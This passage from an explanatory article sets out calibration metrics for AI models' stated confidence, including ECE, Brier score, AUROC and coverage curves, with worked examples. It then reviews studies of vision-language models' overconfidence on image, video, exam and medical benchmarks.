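NCE subtracts confidence from accuracy, so a positive value means underconfidence and a negative one means overconfidence. The ten answers have an NCE of −0.42. The formula in the published paper divides by the number of bins. The one used here comes from Groot's *Confidence is Key*, the thesis version of the study, and fits the published results. The paper and the thesis both misinterpret the sign at one point, describing an NCE of −74.8 percentage points for GPT-3.5 as underconfidence, although the model was right 25% of the time with an average confidence of 99.8%. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of stated confidence in text models, subtracts accuracy from confidence, so a positive gap means overconfidence.

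NCE can be calculated without bins, because the weighted sum is just the overall accuracy minus the average score, or 0.4 − 0.82. This also means that errors in opposite directions cancel out. If all four answers with a score of 0.7 had been right, that bin would have been underconfident by 0.3, while the other bin stayed overconfident by 0.4. The NCE would be only −0.12, but the ECE would be 0.36. Groot gives an artificial case with an NCE of 0 and an ECE of 60 percentage points.

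### The Brier score

The *Brier score* compares every score $c_i$ with the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

A right answer with a 0.9 costs only 0.01, and a wrong one costs 0.81. For the ten answers,

$$\frac{3(0.01) + 3(0.81) + 1(0.09) + 3(0.49)}{10} = 0.402$$

This is a bad result. Lower scores are better, and a model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.4, regardless of the question, would score 0.24. *ConfidenceBench* tested 15 real models, and several did worse than a calibrated random baseline despite reasonable accuracy.

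The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, and a standard formula separates them. If $\bar{y}$ is the overall accuracy and all answers in a bin have the same score,

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_m \tfrac{|B_m|}{N}(\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\sum_m \tfrac{|B_m|}{N}(\text{acc}_m - \bar{y})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

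*Resolution* is large when accuracy is much higher at some scores than at others. The last term depends only on how often the model is right. In the example, the three terms give 0.177 − 0.015 + 0.240 = 0.402. Poor calibration causes nearly all of the avoidable loss, but the resolution is so small that even perfectly calibrated scores would carry little information about which answers are right.

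The choice of measure can change which method looks best. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared stated confidence with agreement among repeated answers on 842 text questions. With ten bins, stated confidence had the lower ECE, 0.033 against 0.068, but agreement had twice the resolution and a better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171. After calibration, stated confidence stayed close to the models' overall accuracy of 28%, which keeps ECE low but gives little information about whether a particular answer is correct.

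### AUROC

The *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (AUROC) measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a random right answer has a higher score than a random wrong one, with half credit for a tie:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

The four right and six wrong answers in the example form 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in nine pairs, the two scores tie in twelve, and the wrong answer has the higher score in three. This gives

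$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{9 + 0.5 \times 12}{24} = 0.625$$

Half of the pairs tie because the model used only two scores. Real models also tend to reuse a few scores. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six text models for a confidence from 0 to 100, and each model's three most common scores covered between 78% and 92% of its answers. GPT-5.2 most often wrote 95. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 for 68% of its answers, so a user can't use the scores to pick out the safest third of those answers.

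Tied scores limit how high the AUROC can be. If 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones have a score of 95, then 64% of the pairs of right and wrong answers tie. Even if every remaining right answer had a score of 100 and every remaining wrong one a score of 0, the AUROC would be only 0.68.

### Accuracy and the share of questions answered

Someone who plans to act on the scores may prefer a curve to a single number. The user sets a cut-off, accepts the answers that score at or above it, and records their accuracy and their share of all answers, called the *coverage*. Repeating this at lower cut-offs produces the curve. In the example, a cut-off of 0.9 gives 60% coverage with 50% accuracy, and a cut-off of 0.7 gives 100% coverage with 40% accuracy. No cut-off is suitable for a user who can tolerate only one error in ten, so the scores are useless for that purpose.

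Many papers plot the error rate, or *risk*, instead of accuracy and report the area under the curve (AURC), for which lower is better. *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2022) also reports the greatest coverage at a fixed risk, and found that a more accurate model doesn't necessarily have greater coverage when the permitted risk is low. The cut-off should come from separate labelled questions, as in *Selective "Selective Prediction"* (2024), because one chosen on the test questions may suit them only by luck.

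Tied scores are a problem for this curve too. If a program sorts the ten answers by score and leaves tied ones in file order, the three correct answers scored 0.9 might happen to come first. The curve would then show 100% accuracy at 30% coverage, which no cut-off could achieve. Meyer and colleagues avoid this by averaging over every possible order of the tied answers.

### Turning scores into probabilities

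Labelled answers can be used to correct the scores. In the example, answers scored 0.9 had an accuracy of 0.5 and answers scored 0.7 had an accuracy of 0.25, so a program can replace every 0.9 with 0.5 and every 0.7 with 0.25.

| Scores for the same ten answers | ECE | NCE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.42 | −0.42 | 0.402 | 0.625 |
| Remapped: 0.5 and 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.625 |
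| Always 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.5 |

Remapping removes the calibration error on these data but can't improve the ranking, because the answers stay in the same order. A low ECE proves little, as the last row shows. A constant score equal to the overall accuracy also has an ECE of 0, but it can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) make the same point in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* and add that calibration depends on the mix of questions. Suppose five of the ten questions were about counting, with one right answer, and five were about landmarks, with three. A constant score of 0.4 would be perfectly calibrated overall, but 0.2 too high for counting and 0.2 too low for landmarks.

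When scores are more varied, researchers usually fit a curve. *Platt scaling* fits an S-shaped curve, and *isotonic regression* fits a staircase that never goes down. *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025) used isotonic regression on its system's confidence scores. The scores then reflected the error rate more accurately, with ECE falling from 0.325 to 0.164, but they were almost no better at identifying which answers were wrong, since AURC only fell from 0.079 to 0.076.

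A rubric average needs this step before it can be read as a probability. The example's scores of 0.9 and 0.7 could have come from rubric averages of 4.6 and 3.8 on a 1-to-5 scale, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Nothing in the rubric links 4.6 to a 90% chance of being right, and the chance estimated from the labelled answers is 50%. AUROC and the accuracy-coverage curve work on the raw averages because they use only the order of the scores. ECE and the Brier score treat each score as a probability, so for an unfitted rubric average they partly measure an arbitrary choice of scale.

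### Small samples, bins and marking errors

The ECE after remapping was bound to be perfect, because the same ten answers were used to make the correction and to test it. A fair test would use new answers, and far more than ten. By the exact method, the 95% interval for three right answers out of six runs from about 0.12 to 0.88. For one out of four, it runs from below 0.01 to about 0.81, so the original 0.7 could still be correct. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), it takes at least 500 samples to detect a calibration error of 10% reliably and 10,000 to detect one of 2%.

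Estimating AUROC reliably requires enough wrong answers as well as enough answers in total. Meyer and colleagues had 99 questions per model but only eight or nine errors, and they warn that this is too few to establish that two methods perform equally well. Easy benchmarks make the shortage worse. In the audit by Yuan and colleagues, about half of the questions had an average accuracy above 90% across twelve models.

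Small bins also inflate ECE. If a perfectly calibrated 0.9 sits alone in its bin, the gap is 0.1 when the answer is right and 0.9 when it is wrong, which averages out at

$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$$

although the true error is zero. Wide bins have the opposite fault, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that bins with equal numbers of answers generally give a less biased result than bins of equal width. The difference can be large when scores bunch together. For the same GPT-5.2 answers to a multiple-choice test, Dai and Wang got an ECE of 0.082 with ten bins of equal width and 0.051 with ten bins of equal size. An ECE without its binning method and sample size is therefore hard to compare with another. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026)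 avoids bins altogether with a smoothed version.

A marking error can distort these metrics as much as a bad choice of bins. Suppose one of the three answers marked wrong with a confidence score of 0.9 was actually right, but exact match missed it. Correcting the mark lowers ECE from 0.42 to 0.32 and raises AUROC from 0.625 to 0.70.

In a large sample, random marking errors matter less than systematic ones. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, proved that marking errors unrelated to the confidence scores make AUROC noisier and may pull it towards 0.5, but don't favour any method. Errors correlated with the scores do favour some methods. They warn in particular against using the same model as both the judge and the source of the confidence scores, since its marking errors may then coincide with its misplaced confidence.

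Poor marking can lower the scores of good methods the most. In one of Ilia and Aziz's tests, stated confidence was the best of seven methods, with an AUROC of 0.92 when people marked the answers. Automated markers that agreed well with people lowered this by 0.11 on average, and mediocre ones lowered it by 0.22. The worst method's AUROC fell by at most 0.07, so the gap between the best and worst methods shrank.

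Marking errors can make a harmful correction to the scores look like an improvement. If exact match rejects a right answer, the squared error of a 0.9 score rises from 0.01 to 0.81, while that of a 0.5 score stays at 0.25. Every such mistake therefore favours the method with the lower score. Feng and colleagues used exact-match labels to choose among the original scores, remapped scores and a constant. On the 141 answers, the chosen scores improved the Brier score by 0.239 under exact-match labels but worsened it by 0.103 under human marks. With a cut-off of 0.8, a user relying on them would have accepted 57 fewer right answers per hundred and rejected only eight more wrong ones. On a fresh set of questions, the loss shrank to 0.017, which could be due to chance.

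## Stated confidence on image and video benchmarks

The octopus photograph belongs to a set that Groot and Valdenegro-Toro named Japanese Uncertain Scenes. They wrote its questions to lower a model's confidence. Some involve counting people or birds, others involve naming a mountain or identifying where a picture was taken, and a few are trick questions. Groot describes one about a picture of sushi, where the correct number of food items is zero because the sushi isn't edible. GPT-4V answered it incorrectly and stated 90% confidence.

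GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision answered every question once. GPT-4V answered each one in a new chat, so that it couldn't use one photograph of Japan to work out the location of the next. It was right 51.2% of the time, with an average confidence of 62.6% and an ECE of 0.113. Gemini was right 50.0% of the time, with an average confidence of 88.4% and an ECE of 0.384. Their accuracy was almost the same, so the difference in ECE comes from the confidence scores.

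The sample is very small, at about forty answers. Its exact size is unclear, because 50.0% of 39 answers would be 19.5. With so few answers, the 95% interval for GPT-4V's accuracy runs from roughly 35% to 67%. GPT-4V's average confidence lies inside that range, so the test can't establish that it was overconfident, but Gemini's average confidence is far above any plausible value for its accuracy.

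GPT-4V's 0% answers also helped its result. When it declined to count the flock of birds and wrote 0%, Groot and Valdenegro-Toro treated this as perfect calibration, since both confidence and accuracy were zero. It was a better reply than Gemini's "100 (80%)", but a model that declined every question with 0% would be useless despite having an ECE of 0. If eight of forty answers were refusals of this kind, the other 32 would have an average confidence of 78% and an accuracy of 64%, a gap of 14 points compared with 11 across all forty.

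For six of the counting questions, the models also had to give a range that they were 95% sure contained the true number. For a photograph of 23 floating lanterns, GPT-4V gave a range of 12 to 22. Gemini's estimate was worse, but its range was narrower, at 15 to 19.

### Damaged images

A model that relies on the picture should become less confident as the picture gets worse. Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do Not Know*, tested this with GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus. They asked 36 ordinary questions ("What color is the plane?"), 29 hard ones from the Japanese set and 13 counting questions. Each picture was shown in its original form and with five levels of noise, blur or JPEG compression. The team checked the more than 3,700 answers by hand, but these answers all come from the same 78 questions, and each point on the curves is based on at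 most 36 answers.

On the ordinary questions, accuracy fell as the damage increased, while confidence barely changed. On the hard ones, expected calibration error (ECE) rose with severity for every model and every kind of damage. GPT-4V, for example, correctly found a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. After noise was added, it reported nothing unusual about the sheep, again with 95% confidence. In some cases confidence fell, but too slowly. As blur increased, Claude changed its answer for where one photograph was taken from the Togetsukyo Bridge in Kyoto to Lake Como in Italy, and its confidence never dropped below 60%.

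GPT-4V had the lowest ECE of the three models, and it also refused to answer the hard questions much more often than the others. The team excluded refusals from both accuracy and ECE, so a model could improve its result by skipping the worst pictures. Skipping them is sensible, but it is different from giving more accurate confidence scores. Refusals can't fully explain the differences in ECE, because the three models refused about equally often on the ordinary questions with noise and still had different ECEs. The type of image damage also mattered. The models often recognised blur, but they sometimes mistook noise for a pointillist painting, which is made of small coloured dots.

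The 95% ranges did worst, containing the true count less than a quarter of the time in most conditions, even on undamaged pictures. The models' single best guesses were often fairly close, so the main fault was that the ranges were too narrow. GPT-4V declined only nine of its 208 counting prompts and Claude declined none, although one picture shows bamboo whose trunks are out of sight and can't be counted.

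In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) gave Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open-weight model, 100 photographs of food with four possible names for each dish. The photographs had six kinds of damage that imitate phone-camera faults. The model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all conditions. Under five kinds of damage, accuracy was at least 0.87, so the nearly constant confidence did little harm. In severe darkness, accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.22, close to chance, but stated confidence still averaged 0.87. A second model, SmolVLM, gave a usable confidence figure in only one of five trial attempts.

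The evidence for the first half of Ferdous's title is weaker than it looks. On undamaged pictures, token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.92 and stated confidence 0.49, but the model was 99% accurate, so there was only one wrong answer to rank. Strong glare is a better test because it produced 13 wrong answers, and there token probabilities scored 0.91 and stated confidence 0.69. In severe darkness, with 78 wrong answers, stated confidence scored slightly higher (0.68 against 0.62), though the two intervals overlap widely. Token probabilities were probably the better guide in ordinary conditions, but neither measure was much good in severe darkness.

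### Ten models on larger benchmarks

Xuan and colleagues tested ten models on much larger public benchmarks. MMMU-Pro has questions from many academic subjects with ten options each, so a guess is rarely right. MathVista and MathVision have math problems with diagrams, Visual SimpleQA has factual questions about what a picture shows, and VideoMMMU has questions about videos, each represented by 32 evenly spaced frames. The researchers instructed the models to reason step by step and then give an answer and a confidence score.

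The team sorted the models into three groups. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini can use the image itself as part of their reasoning. Three others write out long chains of reasoning in text, and five are general models trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Group | MMMU-Pro accuracy | MMMU-Pro ECE | MathVision accuracy | MathVision ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Reasons with images | 73.7% | 0.047 | 56.0% | 0.111 |
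| o4-mini | Reasons with images | 68.7% | 0.174 | 52.4% | 0.327 |
| o1 | Reasons in text | 70.4% | 0.245 | 51.0% | 0.447 |
| Skywork-R1V2 38B | Reasons in text | 55.2% | 0.312 | 39.6% | 0.427 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B Thinking | Reasons in text | 45.2% | 0.433 | 30.5% | 0.598 |
| GPT-4.1 | General | 65.0% | 0.321 | 43.0% | 0.535 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | General | 53.8% | 0.392 | 40.8% | 0.580 |
| InternVL3 78B | General | 55.1% | 0.387 | 34.2% | 0.617 |
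| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | General | 38.7% | 0.496 | 24.9% | 0.660 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B Instruct | General | 38.7% | 0.492 | 28.3% | 0.612 |

These figures also put a ceiling on each model's average confidence. The overall gap between confidence and accuracy can't exceed the average size of the gaps in the bins, so

$$\text{average confidence} \le \text{accuracy} + \text{ECE}$$

Average confidence equals accuracy plus calibration error when no bin is underconfident, and is lower otherwise. For Gemini in the Japanese test, the sum, 0.500 + 0.384, exactly matches its average confidence of 0.884. On MathVision, the sum puts a ceiling on average confidence of 0.965 for GPT-4.1 and 0.957 for o1. The true averages are probably close to these ceilings, since the calibration curves show overconfidence across most of the range for models other than o3. The ceiling for o3 is 0.671, so its average confidence was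 probably much lower than that of the other two.

The difference is even clearer on VideoMMMU, which has separate questions on perceiving, comprehending and applying what a video contains. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 74.9% on perception to 40.8% on application, while its ECE rose from 0.225 to 0.549. Accuracy plus ECE gives an upper limit on average confidence, and this limit barely changed (0.974 and 0.957). If nearly all of the calibration error was overconfidence, GPT-4.1 was about as confident on the application questions as on the perception questions. o3's accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 74.6% to 41.7%, but its ECE only rose from 0.073 to 0.092, so its average confidence on the application questions was at most 0.51.

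On Visual SimpleQA, o4-mini had the lowest ECE, 0.069, followed by o3 with 0.085, o1 with 0.145 and Qwen2.5-VL 7B with 0.252. Xuan and colleagues counted only the questions that a model attempted, so these figures have the same problem with refusals as those in the corrupted-image study.

### The same content as text and as an image

The second setting used a version of MMMU-Pro that puts the whole question inside the image. Both accuracy and calibration got worse, even for o3 and o4-mini, and the general models had ECEs above 0.4. But reading the question from the image is an extra task, so this doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the content as an image.

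The third setting, IsoBench, presents the same problem as an image or as text. For example, a mathematical function appears as a graph or a formula, and a chess position appears as a picture of the board or a list of moves. The instructions are text in both cases. Over all the problems, ECE was 0.265 with images and 0.109 with text for o1, 0.431 and 0.200 for Qwen2.5-VL 72B, and 0.216 and 0.131 for GPT-4.1.

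Most of this gap probably comes from accuracy. On mathematical problems given as text, which Xuan and colleagues describe as relatively easy, Qwen2.5-VL 72B had an ECE of 0.008. A model can get an ECE that low by answering nearly every problem correctly and always stating a confidence near 100%. With images, Qwen2.5-VL 72B was right only 60.3% of the time and had an ECE of 0.353, so its confidence may have averaged as much as 95.6%. Its accuracy fell when it had to read a graph, and its confidence didn't reflect the drop.

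Only o3 had a lower overall ECE with images (0.037) than with text (0.081). With images, its ECE was 0.088 for mathematics, 0.162 for games, 0.094 for science and 0.034 for algorithms. The overall figure can be this low only if overconfidence on some subjects cancels underconfidence on others in the same bins, so it slightly understates o3's miscalibration.

### Does reasoning with images improve calibration?

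Xuan and colleagues suggest that training models to reason with images would make their stated confidence more reliable. Their evidence points that way, but it includes only two models that reason with images, both from OpenAI. They acknowledge this limitation and add that they can't examine how the two models work because OpenAI hasn't published the details.

Differences in accuracy could also explain the ranking by ECE. If every model wrote 95% on every answer, the most accurate would have the lowest ECE. The MMMU-Pro ranking closely fits this pattern, with a rank correlation of −0.97 between accuracy and ECE across the ten models (−1 would mean that one order is the exact reverse of the other). The paper counters that all the models had similar accuracy on the two mathematical benchmarks, but this is true only of MathVista, where accuracy ranged from 42.6% to 50.0%. On MathVision, it ranged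 from 24.9% to 56.0%.

MathVista is therefore the fairer test. On it, o3 had an ECE of 0.242, o4-mini had 0.388, and the other eight models had between 0.418 and 0.485. So o3 was clearly better calibrated than models of similar accuracy, while o4-mini was only slightly better calibrated than Qwen2.5-VL 7B. Comparing o4-mini with o1 also supports the paper's explanation, because their ECEs differ by more than accuracy can account for. o4-mini's ECE was 0.071 lower on MMMU-Pro, where it was slightly less accurate than o1, and 0.120 lower on MathVision, where it was slightly more accurate.

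But on MathVision, the two models that reason with images, o3 and o4-mini, differ from each other more than o4-mini differs from o1. The ECE of o3 was 0.216 lower than that of o4-mini. The ability to reason with images can't fully explain o3's better calibration, because o4-mini has that ability too.

The results on the text versions of IsoBench also cast doubt on the paper's explanation. With no image to reason about, o4-mini and o3 still had the lowest ECEs of the ten models (0.058 and 0.081, against 0.109 for o1). Both are newer than o1, so other changes in training may have improved their calibration on every kind of input. However, their lead over o1 was much larger with images, which supports the paper's explanation. A better experiment would compare one model's calibration with and without the ability to use the image while reasoning.

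The paper also finds a smaller benefit from reasoning in text. o1 had a lower ECE than GPT-4.1 on MMMU-Pro, VideoMMMU, Visual SimpleQA and both mathematical benchmarks, but a higher ECE on IsoBench with images. The evidence from the two Kimi models is weak. On MMMU-Pro, the Thinking version's ECE was 0.059 lower than the Instruct version's, and its accuracy was 6.5 points higher. Average confidence was at most 0.885 for the Thinking version and 0.879 for the Instruct version, so the Thinking version may just have been right more often at the same level of confidence. The Thinking version's ECE was higher on Visual SimpleQA and the perception part of VideoMMMU.

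### Models of 2026

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were still mostly overconfident in a test from August 2026. In *When Seeing Is Not Enough*, Wang and Rambow (2026) gave eight models a grid of 12 to 18 pictures of dogs, baskets or tangrams (abstract figures made of simple shapes). The models had to find the picture that matched a person's description and give a confidence from 0 to 100. In some rounds they received the full description. In others they received only a vague detail and could ask for more, or started with nothing and had to ask yes/no questions. Another model, GPT-5.4, answered the questions.

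With the full description and no questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly 87.5% of the time and GPT-5.5 65.8%. When they started with no description, these figures fell to 56.7% and 59.7%. The models also tended to be less confident in rounds where they were told less and relied more on questions, but their confidence didn't fall enough to match their accuracy. Overconfidence was worst in the rounds with a vague detail or no description. GPT-5.4 changed its choice six times after receiving more information. None of the new choices was right, but its confidence rose by an average of 11.2 points.

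Accuracy explained most of the differences in ECE here too. Wang and Rambow report a rank correlation of −0.96 between the two, almost the same as in the MMMU-Pro results, so they treat ECE as less informative than a plot of confidence against accuracy. More reasoning modestly improved calibration in GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-Mini, the two models they tested for this, with little further gain from medium to high effort. None of the eight models is a version of Claude.

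More models have a calibration figure on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, but only 14% of these require a picture. The leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, reports a root-mean-square calibration error based on stated confidence:

$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

Root-mean-square calibration error gives large gaps between confidence and accuracy more weight than expected calibration error (ECE) does. With the same bins it is never lower than ECE, so the two shouldn't be compared directly. When *Humanity's Last Exam* first came out, models had errors above 80 percentage points and accuracy below 10%. On an earlier version of Scale AI's leaderboard for the test, the most accurate model in August 2025 had 25.3% accuracy and an error of 50 points. By November 2026, the best accuracy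 was 54.8%, with an error of 39 points.

Among the leading models, calibration differs far more than accuracy. The second and third on the November list were right 46.5% and 46.4% of the time, but their errors were 20 and 51. By the same reasoning as before, the second model's average confidence was at most 66.5%. The next row, Claude Sonnet 5.5, has an accuracy of 46.1% and no calibration error. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists the February 2026 results for some well-known models:

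| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 |

Two of these models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, do much better on *ConfidenceBench*, which has 200 text-only questions. They share the best Brier score of the 15 models tested, 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. Claude was even somewhat underconfident on all four types of question. Images can't explain most of the difference, because the questions on Humanity's Last Exam are also mainly text.

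Part of the apparent overconfidence comes from how the organisers chose the exam questions. They accepted a question for review only if several leading models failed it, or did no better than chance when it was multiple choice. A model whose confidence is reasonable elsewhere will therefore look overconfident on these questions. The effect should be weaker for newer models that were not used in the selection. Errors in the answer key probably add to the apparent overconfidence. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

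The leaderboard has no separate calibration error for the roughly 350 questions that need a picture, and poor calibration on them would barely change the overall figure. An extra 20 points of overconfidence on all of these questions would widen the average gap between confidence and accuracy by less than three points.

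## Stated confidence on medical images

In *Revolution or risk*, radiologists at the university hospital in Aachen showed GPT-4V one image from each of 206 X-ray, CT, MRI and angiography examinations, all with clear-cut findings. GPT-4V's top diagnosis was right in 8.3% of cases when it had only the image, and in 29.1% when the prompt also gave the patient's age, sex and main complaint.

The radiologists asked for confidence only in the readings with this clinical context. GPT-4V first gave a diagnosis and named the finding behind it, and then had to state how certain it was on a scale from 0 to 10. It gave a score in 202 cases. All the scores lay between 4 and 8, and even at 8, fewer than half of the diagnoses were right. (An 8 isn't necessarily a claim of an 80% chance, because the prompt described 10 only as "the most certain".)

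The study found no significant link between confidence and accuracy, but its statistics are hard to interpret. The correlation is 0.117 in the text and −0.117 in a figure legend, both with a p-value of 0.776. With 202 separate readings, a correlation of that size would have a p-value of about 0.10. The reported p-value fits much better with a correlation between a handful of averages, one for each confidence score. A test on so few points would miss a weak relationship and probably a moderate one.

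### A score that repeats the answer

In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, Haupt, Weiß and colleagues (2026) used a far larger sample and asked a simpler question, whether an X-ray of a young patient's wrist shows a fracture. The sample was 2,298 X-rays from 1,000 children and teenagers, half of whom had a fracture. Three models from 2024 had to answer yes or no, draw a box around any fracture and give a confidence from 0 to 100. The team counted a patient as positive if any of their X-rays got a "yes". By this rule, GPT-4o was right for 49.9% of patients, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 49.5% and Gemini 1.5 Pro for 54.6%, where guessing would give 50%. A conventional image-recognition network, trained on other patients from the same collection, reached 82.1%.

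| Model | Confidence scores | Average when right | Average when wrong | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Mostly high for "yes" and low for "no" | 56.1 | 65.4 | 0.493 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mostly high; median 90 for "yes", 95 for "no" | 79.0 | 79.2 | 0.488 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90 for 99.4% of images | 90.0 | 90.0 | 0.518 |

Gemini gave nearly the same score every time, so its scores can't help anyone decide which X-rays to check. GPT-4o's scores varied, but they mostly reflected whether it had answered "yes" or "no". A confidence score should be high whenever the model is sure, so a "no" for a plainly healthy wrist should come with a score of perhaps 95. GPT-4o usually gave a low score with its "no", as if the prompt had asked for the chance of a fracture. If every "yes" had a 95 and every "no" had a 5, the score would add nothing to the answer, and a radiologist who asked for the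 least confident cases would get every "no", whether clear or doubtful.

GPT-4o gave higher confidence scores to its "yes" answers, which probably explains why it was more confident when it was wrong. Most of its mistakes were "yes" answers. It reported a fracture in 428 of the 500 patients without one and missed the fracture in only 73 of the 500 patients who had one.

It also complicates the AUROC. In this study, AUROC measures how well a score separates fractured wrists from healthy ones, rather than right answers from wrong ones. The team converted each confidence $c$ into a fracture score:

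$$s = \begin{cases} c/100 & \text{if the answer is yes} \\ 1 - c/100 & \text{if the answer is no} \end{cases}$$

The formula assumes that $c$ is confidence in the answer. A "no" with a confidence of 5 becomes 0.95, the same fracture score as a "yes" with a confidence of 95, so for GPT-4o the conversion wipes out much of the difference between its two answers. Reading GPT-4o's numbers directly as the chance of a fracture would be fairer, but it wouldn't rescue them. The AUROC of a score that only repeats a yes/no answer is the average of two shares, the fractures that the model detects and the healthy wrists that it clears. For GPT-4o's patients, this is

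$$\frac{0.854 + 0.144}{2} = 0.499$$

### Stated reliance on the image

In *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-4 With Vision in Neuroradiology Board-Style Exam Questions*, Sussan, Brawley and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4V 29 cases, each with a clinical history, brain or other nervous-system scans, and four possible diagnoses. The model had to choose a diagnosis and state what percentage of its decision came from the images and what percentage from the text. Its stated image reliance averaged 62.8% in the 22 cases it got right and 76.7% in the seven it got wrong, and was at least 70% in all seven. Sussan and colleagues suggest that high image reliance could serve as a warning sign, but say that the 70% threshold needs validation on larger and more varied sets of cases.

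A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 29 cases. But a usable warning sign has to work on new cases, and there is very little evidence that this one would. The threshold comes from the same seven errors that it appears to catch. Even setting that aside, the 95% interval for seven out of seven is 59% to 100%, so the threshold might miss four errors in ten. GPT-4V was also given each case only once. It can give a different diagnosis or percentage for the same prompt, so a flagged case might not be flagged again.

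The threshold may not work on other material either. Sussan and colleagues cite an earlier study of general case reports in which GPT-4V attributed only about 30% of its decisions to images and was right 44.4% of the time. A 70% threshold would probably have missed many of those errors. Case difficulty could also explain the pattern, since an informative history makes a case easier and gives GPT-4V a reason to credit the text. Sussan and colleagues did not test GPT-4V with the images or the text removed, so the percentages may be after-the-fact explanations that have little to do with how it reached its answers.

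### Model size, prompts and medical training

In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger models or better prompts would reduce overconfidence. They gave 2,012 questions from three medical image benchmarks to eight open-weight models with 2 to 38 billion parameters, drawn from three families (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 and LLaVA-NeXT). A third of the questions were yes/no, and the rest needed a short written answer.

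The researchers tried six ways of asking for confidence. The simplest prompt asked for a percentage along with the answer. Others asked for step-by-step reasoning first, put the confidence question in a second message, warned that the model would be punished for confident mistakes, or asked for a phrase such as "highly likely". The sixth asked for three guesses with a probability for each. Among the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the simplest prompt had an average ECE of 0.243 on yes/no questions and 0.419 on written answers. Only the three-guess prompt consistently improved calibration, and its ECE on written answers was still 0.356. Tian and colleagues had found a much larger improvement from a similar prompt on text questions.

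The stated scores contained some information about which written answers were right, with an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.71 for the three models of this size, compared with 0.52 to 0.60 on yes/no questions. Marking errors probably exaggerated the overconfidence on written answers a little, since the judge model tended to reject acceptable paraphrases. But its verdicts matched GPT-5's on 92.2% of a sample of 500 answers, so strict marking can't explain most of an ECE of 0.419.

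The study's results on model size are based on agreement among repeated answers, not stated confidence. From the smallest Qwen3-VL model to the largest, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 65.1% and average agreement rose from 86.0% to 95.4%, so the gap stayed at about 30 points. Calibration improved in eight of the comparisons between neighbouring sizes and got worse in seven. Stated confidence may still become better calibrated with size, as *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* found within the GPT-5 series on medical questions.

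Training a model on medical material does not by itself make its stated confidence reliable. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) measured the stated confidence of MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, before applying their own calibration method. On three increasingly hard benchmarks, its accuracy fell from 70.5% to 45.5% and then 23.8%, while its ECE rose from 0.146 to 0.445 and then 0.656. Adding accuracy and ECE, as before, puts its average confidence at no more than about 85%, 90% and 89%. If most of the calibration error was overconfidence, MedGemma was about as confident on the hardest benchmark as on the easiest. AUROC fell from 0.628 to 0.533 and then 0.486, so the confidence scores were almost useless for picking out mistakes on the two harder benchmarks.

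### Better results from newer models

The evidence on models from late 2025 and 2026 is more encouraging. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 94 quiz cases from the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine. Each case had a brief clinical note, at least one ultrasound image and five possible answers. Each model answered every case 20 times, so the team could compare the confidence stated in its first reply with the agreement among all 20.

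| Model | Accuracy of first answer | ECE | Brier score | Brier score if confidence always equalled accuracy | AUROC, first stated confidence | AUROC, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.0% | 0.176 | 0.230 | 0.221 | 0.719 | 0.740 |
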